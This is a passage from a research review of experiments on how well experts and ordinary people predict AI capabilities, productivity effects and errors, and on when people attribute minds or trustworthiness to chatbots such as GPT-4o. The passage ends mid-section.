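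A later survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gave a similar result. It asked for forecasts of the time horizon that METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures for software tasks. This is the length of task, in human experts' working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

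Expertise made little difference to that forecast. It mattered more for when a model would manage eight-hour tasks: the median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. Experts also disagreed a lot with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in expert forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty, so some panel members must have been much closer than the median.

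### Forecasts of AI's effect on work

Experts have also overestimated AI's effect on programmers' productivity, so they can't correct their errors by simply raising all their forecasts. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on software projects where they had an average of five years' experience. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools.

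For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results imply that the programmers expected to take 76 minutes with AI, believed after the study that they had taken 80, and actually took 119. The researchers also described the study in detail to outside experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The 54 machine-learning experts expected 62 minutes and the 34 economists expected 61, so knowing about machine learning gave no visible advantage.

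The programmers could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Their work regularly tests this kind of judgement, but they rarely do the same task with and without AI, so they have little chance to learn from experience that they are wrong about how much difference AI makes.

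Forecasting how AI will affect work also means forecasting how people will use it. Lin cites a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so an accurate estimate of the model's ability would have been a bad estimate of how much it helped the doctors.

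The finding of a slowdown may well be out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that ten of the original programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. For the same reason, it calls the data only very weak evidence of the size of the change.

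It is also unclear whether programmers now judge their own speed better. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they learned caution from the earlier trial, but they may have overcorrected or do work in which AI helps less.

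### Forecasts of experiments and single answers

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 25 researchers in natural language processing could predict which of two ideas from published research had done better on a set of tests. A pair might be two ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, for example. Five researchers with a relevant background judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right for 48.9 per cent of them, about the same as chance.

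Counting only the best researcher on each topic raises the figure to 60 per cent, but this overstates their skill, because Wen and colleagues picked the best using the same answers. The sample is also so small that the majority's true accuracy could plausibly be between about 35 and 63 per cent. The outcomes were still partly predictable, since an LLM that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could search older papers, got 64.4 per cent of the same questions right. Ideas that involved more complicated mathematics often misled the researchers.

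LLMs can also predict the results of some experiments without such special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five LLMs how changes to machine-learning programs would affect their scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82 per cent of the changes. However, its predictions explained only about half of the variation in the results, and it underestimated large effects. Bansal and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so the study can't show whether human experts would have done better.

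Experts may be better at judging which outcomes they can predict than at predicting them. In *SciPredict* (2026), human specialists making predictions about experiments in the natural sciences were right only about 20 per cent of the time. They were right on 80 per cent of the questions they had rated most feasible to predict and on 5 per cent of those they had rated infeasible. If AI researchers can judge feasibility this well, their forecasts could be useful despite a poor average. Wen and colleagues asked only for a choice and a reason, so their results don't show whether AI researchers can do this.

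Even the questions about research ideas concern averages, because the better idea is the one that performs better over many test items. There is much less evidence on whether specialists can predict what one model will do with a new input. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) had people predict a model's choices and examined whether those with more AI experience were more accurate. But it counted people as experienced if they used AI heavily, paid for it or had used that particular model, none of which requires technical knowledge. People who agreed that AI makes decisions similar to humans' had errors about 8 per cent smaller, so thinking of AI as human-like may have helped somewhat.

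Explaining how an LLM reached an answer is harder still. Some LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be an accurate record of how they reached the answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked 80 people to judge which parts of such texts had influenced other parts. No participant got more than half the questions right. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics did no better than the rest, and neither did frequent users of AI or people already familiar with reasoning texts. However, a technical background doesn't necessarily include knowledge of how LLMs work, so researchers who study the internal workings of these models might have done better.

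## Experiments on predicting what an AI system will do

Most users guess how an AI system will do on the next task from what they have seen it get right or wrong, not from studying how it reaches its answers. This usually works with people, because someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add fractions. It doesn't always work with AI systems. ChatGPT, for example, has passed an MBA exam but has also miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Several experiments have tested whether people still judge AI as they would judge a person, and how far this misleads them.

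### Inferring ability from one answer

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, start from a simple theory of how people judge one another, which they call the ability model. Each solver has a single level of ability, each task has a level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that success is better evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and that failure is better evidence of low ability when the task is easy. Designers of school tests estimate pupils' ability with models that have the same properties.

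Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. A strong pupil solves 95 per cent of easy problems and 50 per cent of hard ones, and a weak pupil solves 60 per cent and 10 per cent. If the pupil fails an easy problem, Bayes' rule gives

P(strong | fails easy problem) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.11

Strong pupils fail half of the hard problems, so failing a hard problem is weaker evidence. The same calculation gives 0.36. Before seeing any answer, the teacher should expect the pupil to solve 30 per cent of hard problems. The table shows how one answer changes that expectation.

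| What the teacher sees | Chance that the pupil is strong | Expected success on the next hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy problem | 11% | 14% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 36% | 24% |
| Success on an easy problem | 61% | 35% |
| Success on a hard problem | 83% | 43% |

The teacher's reasoning is sound, but it depends on knowing which problems are easy for the pupil. Someone who judges an AI in this way will go wrong if the tasks that are easy for people aren't easy for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux use the name "human projection" for the habit of judging an AI by the features of a task that matter for people. For difficulty, they write it as a weighted average:

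perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

A person with λ = 0 doesn't project at all, and a person with λ = 1 assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI. In Dreyfuss and Raux's account, λ is larger when a person has only vague information about what is hard for the AI. They decline to call projection a bias because somebody who knows little about AI and a lot about people may do well to start from what is hard for people.

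### Predicting ChatGPT's maths results

To test for projection, the researchers needed tasks whose difficulty for humans didn't predict AI performance. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international maths and science test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. Adults recruited online attempted the problems, and the researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the share who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, in its August 2023 version, got 82 per cent right, and the adults averaged 67 per cent. ChatGPT failed about one in five problems whether people found them easy or hard.

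The researchers then had 911 people attempt ten problems and afterwards estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving each one. Another 222 people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen adult. Participants earned more money for accurate estimates.

People's estimates of ChatGPT's chance of solving a problem fell by 0.32 percentage points for each extra percentage point of adults who got the problem wrong, compared with 0.65 points when the predictions were about a person. Accurate estimates for ChatGPT would have been roughly the same however many adults got the problem wrong. People gave it about a 90 per cent chance on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest, so they overestimated it on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones.

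The slope for ChatGPT was only half as steep, but people may have thought of ChatGPT much as they would think of a person who is good at maths. They thought it was better at maths than the average person, and a strong solver's success should fall more slowly as problems get harder. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about human solvers, Dreyfuss and Raux found a slope of −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT. The shallower slope therefore does not necessarily mean that people projected only by half.

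That can't be the whole explanation, because human difficulty alone accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in estimates for ChatGPT, compared with 39 per cent of the variation in estimates for people. Of the estimates for ChatGPT, 43 per cent were exactly 100 per cent. Participants seem to have expected ChatGPT to work like a calculator on many problems, though few gave an estimate of 100 per cent every time.

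Participants next estimated the chance that a solver would succeed on a difficult problem, learned how the solver had done on another problem, and revised their estimate. Their revisions followed the ability model. According to the fitted trend, ChatGPT's success on a typical hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than its success on a typical easy one, and its failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than its failure on a hard one. The difficulty of a failed problem had about twice as much influence when people judged a human solver. The evidence that people mark an AI down for failing easy problems is therefore weaker than the evidence that they give it credit for solving hard ones.

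### Dividing work between people and an AI

Projection can also affect which tasks people hand over. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, under their assumptions, someone who projects fully will never settle on using AI for only the easy tasks or only the hard ones. If a firm tries an AI on hard tasks and it outperforms the staff, the firm concludes that the AI has more ability. In the ability model, a more able solver does better on every task, so the firm hands over the easy tasks too. If the AI does worse than the staff, the firm drops it altogether. A firm that never tries the AI gets no evidence to change its mind.

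The experiment recreated this choice with two sets of maths problems. People solved 78 per cent of the easy set and 23 per cent of the hard set, and the AI solved 66 per cent of both. Participants made 60 practice choices between a random person and the AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose who would do ten problems of each kind. The success rates imply these average scores:

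| Final choice | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| People for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

Some participants met the AI as "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and gave answers that appeared on the screen as if someone were typing. Others met the same AI as a "black box", without a name or any human references. The researchers expected the black-box presentation to make people less sure that the AI's strengths would match a person's. Of the 59 people who met Morgan, 34 per cent gave it everything, compared with 15 per cent of the 58 who met the black box. In the Morgan group, 55 per cent chose the best split, compared with 73 per cent in the black-box group.

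The first of these differences is better supported than the second. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it didn't increase the share who chose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants hadn't realised which problems were hard for people. For the later sample, they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school".

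The black-box presentation also lowered people's overall expectations of the AI, which could have made them less willing to use it for reasons unrelated to projection, but adjusting for their initial expectations made little difference to the result. The name, logo and wording all changed together, so it is less clear which of them mattered.

The researchers chose success rates that made overuse likely, so the 34 per cent isn't an estimate of how often real firms overuse AI either. Giving the AI everything led to 1.2 fewer problems solved out of 20 than the best split, whereas refusing to use it led to 4.3 fewer. If an AI improves over time, the theory predicts that people who project will start using it too late and then use it for too much.

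### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData, a website for parents founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey compares a user's question with a stock of prepared questions and displays the answer to the closest one if it is similar enough. "Looking up the answer in a database" is a nearly correct description of Dewey, though mostly wrong for ChatGPT. People have checked the stored answers, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

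The program's measure of similarity differs slightly from a person's, so some of its mistakes look much stranger than others. When parents asked which brand of car seat to buy, one reply explained where in the car to install the seat and another discussed brands of baby food. Neither reply answers the question, but a person might make the first mistake.

The researchers selected five pairs of real conversations. In each pair, the users wanted the same thing and got replies that other parents had rated equally useless, but one reply was a more understandable mistake than the other. The researchers then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful replies followed by two useless ones. Depending on the group, the useless replies were either both understandable mistakes or both strange ones.

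Participants' estimates of how often Dewey answers correctly fell in both groups, but the drop was 80 per cent larger after the strange mistakes. When the researchers offered a link either to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles, 49 per cent of the group that had seen understandable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39 per cent of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 per cent of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3 per cent of the second (about 6 people) used it. Because these numbers are so small, the choice of link is much stronger evidence than the later use.

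Both groups judged the same chatbot, and most of its answers are useful. However, the participants had seen only five replies, so it was reasonable for them to learn what they could from the mistakes. Still, a parent who asks about car seats will notice at once that a reply about baby food is no help, so the mistakes that put people off most were probably the less dangerous ones.

### Generalising from one subject to another

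The ability model applies within one field, such as maths. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) examined how people generalise across fields. They define a "human generalization function", which maps a question and an LLM's answer to a person's resulting belief about whether the LLM will answer another question correctly.

They estimated this function from 18,972 judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in standard LLM tests on subjects such as law, literature and mathematics. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

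For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those in later rounds. Given two new pairs, one that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT would rank them correctly about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a simpler method that used only whether the LLM's first answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

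Vafa and colleagues use a hypothetical example to explain why a more capable model can perform worse when people use it. One LLM can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the second LLM solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all of mathematics. If that user asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong. A user who correctly understands the first LLM will use it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers.

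To look for this effect in real models, they scored each answer with the formula

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the user's belief that the answer will be right. The formula rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The number α sets how much the wrong answers count. At α = 1 it represents a user who relies on the model when the chance of a right answer seems better than 50 per cent, and at α = 99 one who demands 99 per cent. The researchers didn't ask people about every model. They estimated b with BERT and compared it with the models' actual answers.

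Among eight LLMs, GPT-4 scored best for the 50 per cent user (0.569) and worst for the 99 per cent user (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that the largest models can create false confidence where mistakes are serious. GPT-4's last place is a fragile result, since all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 for the 99 per cent user and the comparison used only 500 sampled pairs of questions.

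Before comparing models, the researchers divide each score by the highest score the model could have received, given its mix of right and wrong answers. At α = 99, the result is close to the average doubt people feel about the questions a model gets wrong, so GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. The scores suggest that people were no better at predicting GPT-4's mistakes than those of weaker models. They don't show that a cautious user would come to more harm with GPT-4, because GPT-4 would also make fewer mistakes on the same questions.

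### When people predict well

In the maths experiments, people applied a familiar idea about difficulty to a system it didn't fit. In the feed-ranking experiment by Popowski and colleagues, people predicted an algorithm much better when it followed a familiar, coherent idea in roughly the way they would have applied it themselves. The researchers call such an algorithm available, compact and aligned, and theorise that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets all three criteria.

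Ranking by likes is *available* to social media users, who think of likes at once, but few would think of counting commas. Likes, views and reposts together are *compact*, since they can count as one idea, "engagement", whereas likes minus toxicity plus recency has no such unity. An *aligned* algorithm gives the same result as a person who applies the same idea. (This is different from the usual meaning of "alignment" in AI, which concerns human values and goals.)

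All three depend on the person as well as the algorithm. A chess expert sees a familiar formation where a beginner sees separate pieces, so a rule about formations may be compact only for the expert. These are some of the algorithms in the experiment:

| The algorithm ranks posts by | How it works | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | Count | None |
| Writing quality | LLM | None |
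| First-person pronouns | Count | Available |
| References to time | LLM | Available |
| Writing quality if a post has many likes, and the reverse if it has few | LLM and a fixed rule | Compact |
| Number of likes, with random changes | Count and chance | Aligned |

For algorithms that met all three criteria, participants correctly chose the higher-ranked of two posts 85 per cent of the time. For the rest, they were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Every algorithm that met all three criteria was easier to predict than any that didn't. The lowest accuracy in the first group was 79.6 per cent, and the highest in the second was 61.6 per cent. Popowski and colleagues found no clear benefit from meeting only one or two of the criteria.

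Participants who understood the algorithm could usually predict what it would do. Those who described it exactly made correct predictions 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those whose description was completely wrong. When the algorithm met all three criteria, 61 per cent of participants described it well or exactly, compared with fewer than 1 per cent for the other algorithms. People who couldn't work out the algorithm tended to assume that it used familiar factors such as engagement. When engagement did not affect the ranking, 44 per cent still thought that it did.

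Some participants predicted an algorithm's rankings well despite misunderstanding how it worked. In the posts used for the likes algorithm, ranking by reposts gave the same order as ranking by likes, so anyone who thought the algorithm used reposts would have got every answer right. One participant put shorter posts first and scored 87 per cent on an algorithm that combined likes, reposts and views. These participants might have done worse with a different set of posts.

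The theory is partly true by definition, because a person who knows the idea behind an algorithm and applies it exactly as the algorithm does must predict correctly. The more informative finding is that so many people worked out the idea from one ranked feed and some practice questions with feedback. The task made this easier than it would be in ordinary life, because every post was about politics and each question compared a post from near the top of the ranking with one from near the bottom. The researchers also decided for themselves which algorithms met which criteria.

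Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that predicting an algorithm's errors may require knowing how it works internally. Errors are often what chatbot users most need to predict. A user can guess that an LLM will separate posts about food from posts about football without knowing which posts it will misclassify.

Their criteria also help to explain the maths results. The idea that harder problems are harder for ChatGPT too comes readily to mind and is easy to apply, but it wasn't aligned with what ChatGPT 3.5 did. Expecting an AI to act like a person should help when its behaviour is closer to a person's. This may be why, in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, people who thought that AI makes decisions similarly to humans were slightly better at predicting a model's choices.

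### Evidence from newer models

The maths experiments used a model from 2023, and the models Vafa and colleagues tested are about as old. Nobody seems to have repeated either study with current models. A current LLM would probably solve almost all of the school problems, easy and hard. If so, the people who gave Morgan everything would be making the best choice, and projection would only lead people to underestimate the AI on hard problems. People may well still project, but how much harm this does depends on which mistakes a model still makes.

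How well people do on a task can be a fair guide to how well AI systems do on it. *HUME* (2025) compared people and nine LLMs, including GPT-5, on 19 combinations of text task and language. The LLMs tended to score higher on the combinations where people scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.52 for the LLMs' average scores and 0.47 for GPT-5 (where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). These results are for whole tasks, but a user usually wants to know about a single question.

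The closest recent follow-up on how people react to AI mistakes is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. The researchers planted these errors, so the results don't depend on how good any particular model was.

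Participants then stated the most they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average offer was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. People offered 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Human projection would lead one to expect a clearer difference.

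The payments may be too imprecise to answer the question. A person who didn't mind risk should have offered about 45 cents if they expected the tool to succeed nine times out of ten, and 25 cents if they expected it to succeed half the time. The actual offers varied much less, perhaps partly because participants had to write the instructions themselves and doubted their own ability. On a questionnaire, people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them did fall slightly more after failures on easy tasks.

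Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care how clearly they can see a system's limits, as well as whether those limits match their expectations. People rely on a calculator, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In the experiment, failures confined to the simplest diagrams formed a pattern that people could have noticed, even if it surprised them. The researchers propose making the pattern harder to spot, for example by tying failures to unusual characters in the labels. They expect this to deter people more than failures on easy tasks did.

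The type of failure did affect participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. Among them, those who had seen five failures on easy diagrams offered significantly less than those who had seen five on hard ones. This comparison was unplanned, but the result fits the idea that people who know less about AI rely more on what humans find difficult when judging it.

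## Experiments on when people see a mind in AI

People can assume that hard problems are hard for ChatGPT without supposing that it has a mind. They go further when they anthropomorphize it, which means attributing human characteristics, such as feelings, intentions or character, to something that isn't human. Psychologists studied how people anthropomorphize gods, pets and alarm clocks long before chatbots could converse well, and researchers now use the theories from that work to explain how people respond to LLMs.

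### Theories from before LLMs

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers. In one experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more highly when they gave the rating on that computer than on a different one, much as people are more polite about someone to their face. Yet participants denied that they would treat a computer this way. Nass argued that cues such as language and turn-taking trigger social habits without any belief that the machine is human. On this view, people can be polite to a chatbot regardless of what they think it is.

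In *On seeing human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo use three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise some things more than others, and more at some times than others. The first is how easily knowledge about people comes to mind and fits the thing, so a robot with a face should seem more human than a toaster. The second is the wish to explain and predict what the thing will do. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley gives the example of a car, which nobody thinks about when it starts, but when it doesn't, "then you give it a mind". The third is the wish for company. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* reports that lonelier people in a sample of 178 anthropomorphised more, as in earlier research, and that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship reduced the tendency.

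Researchers have also studied what kind of mind people see. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people's judgements often fall along two dimensions. The first covers planning, self-control and communication. Psychologists call it "agency", but "intelligence" is less confusing because agency has several other meanings in debates about AI. The second is experience, which covers feelings such as pain, pleasure and hunger. Someone might think a chess computer has plenty of intelligence but no experience. Waytz and Young (2014) proposed in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* that people who want to predict something focus more on its intelligence, while people who want company focus more on its experience. They also noted that the two kinds of judgement mostly rose and fell together in earlier studies.

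### Unpredictable gadgets

If people see minds in things because they want to predict them, they should see more of a mind in a machine that is hard to predict. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, began testing this by surveying students about their computers. Students whose computers went wrong more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or its own beliefs and desires (0.34 among another 63). These correlations don't show that the malfunctions were the cause, because students who knew little about computers may have had more trouble with them and also been more willing to talk about them as people.

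The experiments that followed are better evidence. In one, 32 people rated 30 gadgets from short descriptions. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that Clocky would do one or the other, with no mention of the owner choosing which.

In another experiment, 55 museum visitors typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they thought was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. The answers were random, except that the researchers fixed the proportions of yes and no. In a further study, 63 people watched videos of a robot, and some had to guess what it would do next, earning a dollar for each correct guess. The table shows average ratings for qualities such as having a mind of its own, intentions, consciousness and emotions.

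| Machine | Unpredictable, or people paid to predict | Comparison | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets | 2.02 | 1.69 | 1 to 7 |
| Asimo | 1.87 (half yes, half no) | 1.57 (80% yes) and 1.26 (80% no) | 1 to 5 |
| Robot in videos | 2.20 | 1.65 | 1 to 7 |

All the differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but all the ratings are near the bottom of the scale, so unpredictability seems to have moved people from seeing almost no mind to seeing slightly more. The Asimo result also depends on the comparison with the version that mostly answered no, because the difference from the version that mostly answered yes could be due to chance.

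The gadget descriptions varied how much control the owner had as well as how predictable the gadget was. A clock that always ran away, whatever its owner wanted, might also seem to have a mind of its own, even though it was predictable. The videos avoid this problem because everyone saw the same robot. However, the people who were paid also rated the robot slightly higher on qualities such as efficiency and strength, so perhaps they just watched more closely and rated everything higher.

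Waytz and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that people think of humans as unpredictable, so an unpredictable gadget reminds them of a human. They asked 39 people which kind of movement is more typical of a human, and 24 chose predictable movement, which makes this explanation less likely.

They also tested whether seeing a mind in something satisfies the wish to predict it. Another 42 people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes, and were told to think of two of them in human terms and the other two objectively. Participants felt better able to understand and predict the two they had humanised, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers didn't check whether participants really could. Schuff and colleagues found that people can feel just as able to predict a program after it becomes more random, so seeing a mind in a machine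 may make it feel more familiar to people without improving their predictions.

Nobody seems to have repeated the gadget experiment with LLMs. Varying a chatbot's temperature would be an easy way to do it, but a very random chatbot would also write worse, and people might react to the worse writing rather than the randomness.

### Conversations with GPT-4o in ten countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), people talked to an AI system before rating it, whereas participants in the gadget experiment only read descriptions. Between August and October 2024, 1,100 people in ten countries spent four or five minutes chatting in their own language with GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, about everyday subjects such as food. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed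 not to claim to be human or to have a body or emotions.

Participants then rated the chatbot on five-point scales, such as one from "completely machine-like" to "completely humanlike". Based on the top two points of each scale, 68 per cent rated it humanlike, 90 per cent intelligent, 78 per cent empathetic and 75 per cent conscious.

Human-likeness ratings averaged 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Countries culturally more distant from the United States tended to give higher ratings, but with only ten countries, this pattern could easily be due to chance. Ratings rose with age up to a point and then fell. They did not vary significantly with how much people had used AI, whereas in Colombatto and Fleming's 2024 survey, people more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to it.

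The researchers also asked participants to describe in their own words what made them feel they were or weren't talking to a human. About 32 per cent mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24 per cent whether the chatbot understood their point of view, 23 per cent how fast it replied and 18 per cent whether it seemed authentic. Only 9 per cent mentioned intelligence and 5.5 per cent empathy. Fewer than 0.5 per cent (at most five people) mentioned consciousness, and the same was true of morality, warmth and having a soul.

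These percentages are approximate because an LLM sorted the answers into 38 categories. Two researchers who independently sorted a sample of 100 answers agreed only modestly (an average kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The LLM's match with their combined judgements was also moderate (an average F1 score of 0.53, where 1 means it chose exactly the same labels). Errors on this scale could change the order of the common answers, but it is unlikely that hundreds of people mentioned consciousness and the LLM missed it.

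Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people see chatbots as human-like because of how they write and respond, not because they imagine a sentient machine. The answers support the claim about writing and responding better than the claim about sentience. Participants were asked for evidence, and people can't observe consciousness in a chat. Someone explaining why they thought a stranger online was human would probably also mention quick, relevant replies, even though they took the stranger's consciousness for granted. So the lack of references to consciousness doesn't show that the 75 per cent didn't mean what they said.

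### Human-like design, trust and engagement

For a second study, the researchers built four versions of the GPT-4o chatbot and randomly assigned them to 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Each version combined one of two presentations with one of two levels of sociability. One presentation used a robot emoji and a steady, neutral style, while the other used a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. The more sociable versions were warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable ones kept to facts and the task.

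Human-like presentation alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points on the five-point scale, and sociability alone raised them by 0.18. Together they raised them by 0.39, almost exactly the sum. Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly. This may be partly because ratings of intelligence and consciousness were already high in the first study, which left little room for them to rise.

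The varied speed and length made the chatbot less regular, but the name, the emoji and the informal language changed at the same time. Any of these changes could have produced the effect of presentation, so the effect isn't clear evidence of a link between unpredictability and anthropomorphism.

To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, which were worth money. A participant could send any number of points, x, to the chatbot, which received three times as many and decided how many, y, to return. The participant's final score was

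100 − x + y

so sending points paid off only if the chatbot returned more than a third of what it received. Participants learned that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points.

People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like version as to the least human-like one, and the study was large enough to rule out an average difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. People also didn't report trusting the human-like versions significantly more. But the study tested whether people expect a self-interested chatbot to share, so it is only weak evidence of whether they would believe what a chatbot told them about a medicine.

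People engaged more with the most human-like version, sending it 0.25 standard deviations more messages. Some of those messages may only have been answers, because that version also wrote more and asked more questions.

The results differed between countries in ways the averages don't show. In Brazil, human-like design made people more engaged, more inclined to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a friend, and they reported more trust in it. In Japan, people who used the version with a human-like presentation but no added sociability were less inclined to use it again, saw it less as a friend and reported less trust. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with human-like machines and therefore quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

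This explanation is speculative. The most human-like version raised ratings of human-likeness in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but the effects in Japan, India and Egypt were not significant. Japanese participants may therefore have disliked the irregular replies or the emojis without seeing the chatbot as any more human.

There were also only about 100 people per version in each country. The researchers made 108 estimates, covering six outcomes, three comparisons and six countries, and about five would look significant by chance even if human-like design had no effect anywhere. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory. I think the pooled result on trust is much firmer than the contrast between Brazil and Japan.

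### Warmth, competence and empathy

Sociability in that study combined several qualities, which Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal amounts of two qualities at a time. For 58 participants, the qualities were warmth (friendliness) and competence (ability and coherence). For another 57, they were affective empathy (sharing someone's feelings) and cognitive empathy (working out what someone is feeling or thinking).

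Each participant had two exchanges with each of the nine combinations, for a total of 2,070 exchanges. The table shows how much average ratings on a seven-point scale rose between the minimal and maximal versions.

| Quality | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | 2.31 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | No significant effect |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |

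Most of each increase came between the minimal and medium versions, so making an already fairly friendly chatbot friendlier may gain little. Competence raised trust much more than warmth did, as one would hope, since the least competent versions were meant to give poor answers. The results also show that a chatbot can seem more human without seeming more trustworthy, for example when it appears to share the user's feelings.

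Warmth raised trust somewhat in Kadambi's study, whereas Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no overall effect of sociability. One likely reason is that Kadambi's participants met nine versions of the chatbot in a row and could compare a cold one directly with a friendly one, while participants in the other study met only one version. The samples were also very different. Kadambi's participants came from the Los Angeles area, including a university's volunteer pool, and their average age was under 21.

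The subject of conversation explained little of the variation in the ratings, though Kadambi and colleagues had expected it to matter too. They report stronger effects for personal subjects such as relationship advice than for biology or American history, but no two subjects differed reliably after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Why the figures differ so much

Researchers have reported very different figures for how much of a mind people see in machines, even when they asked at around the same time:

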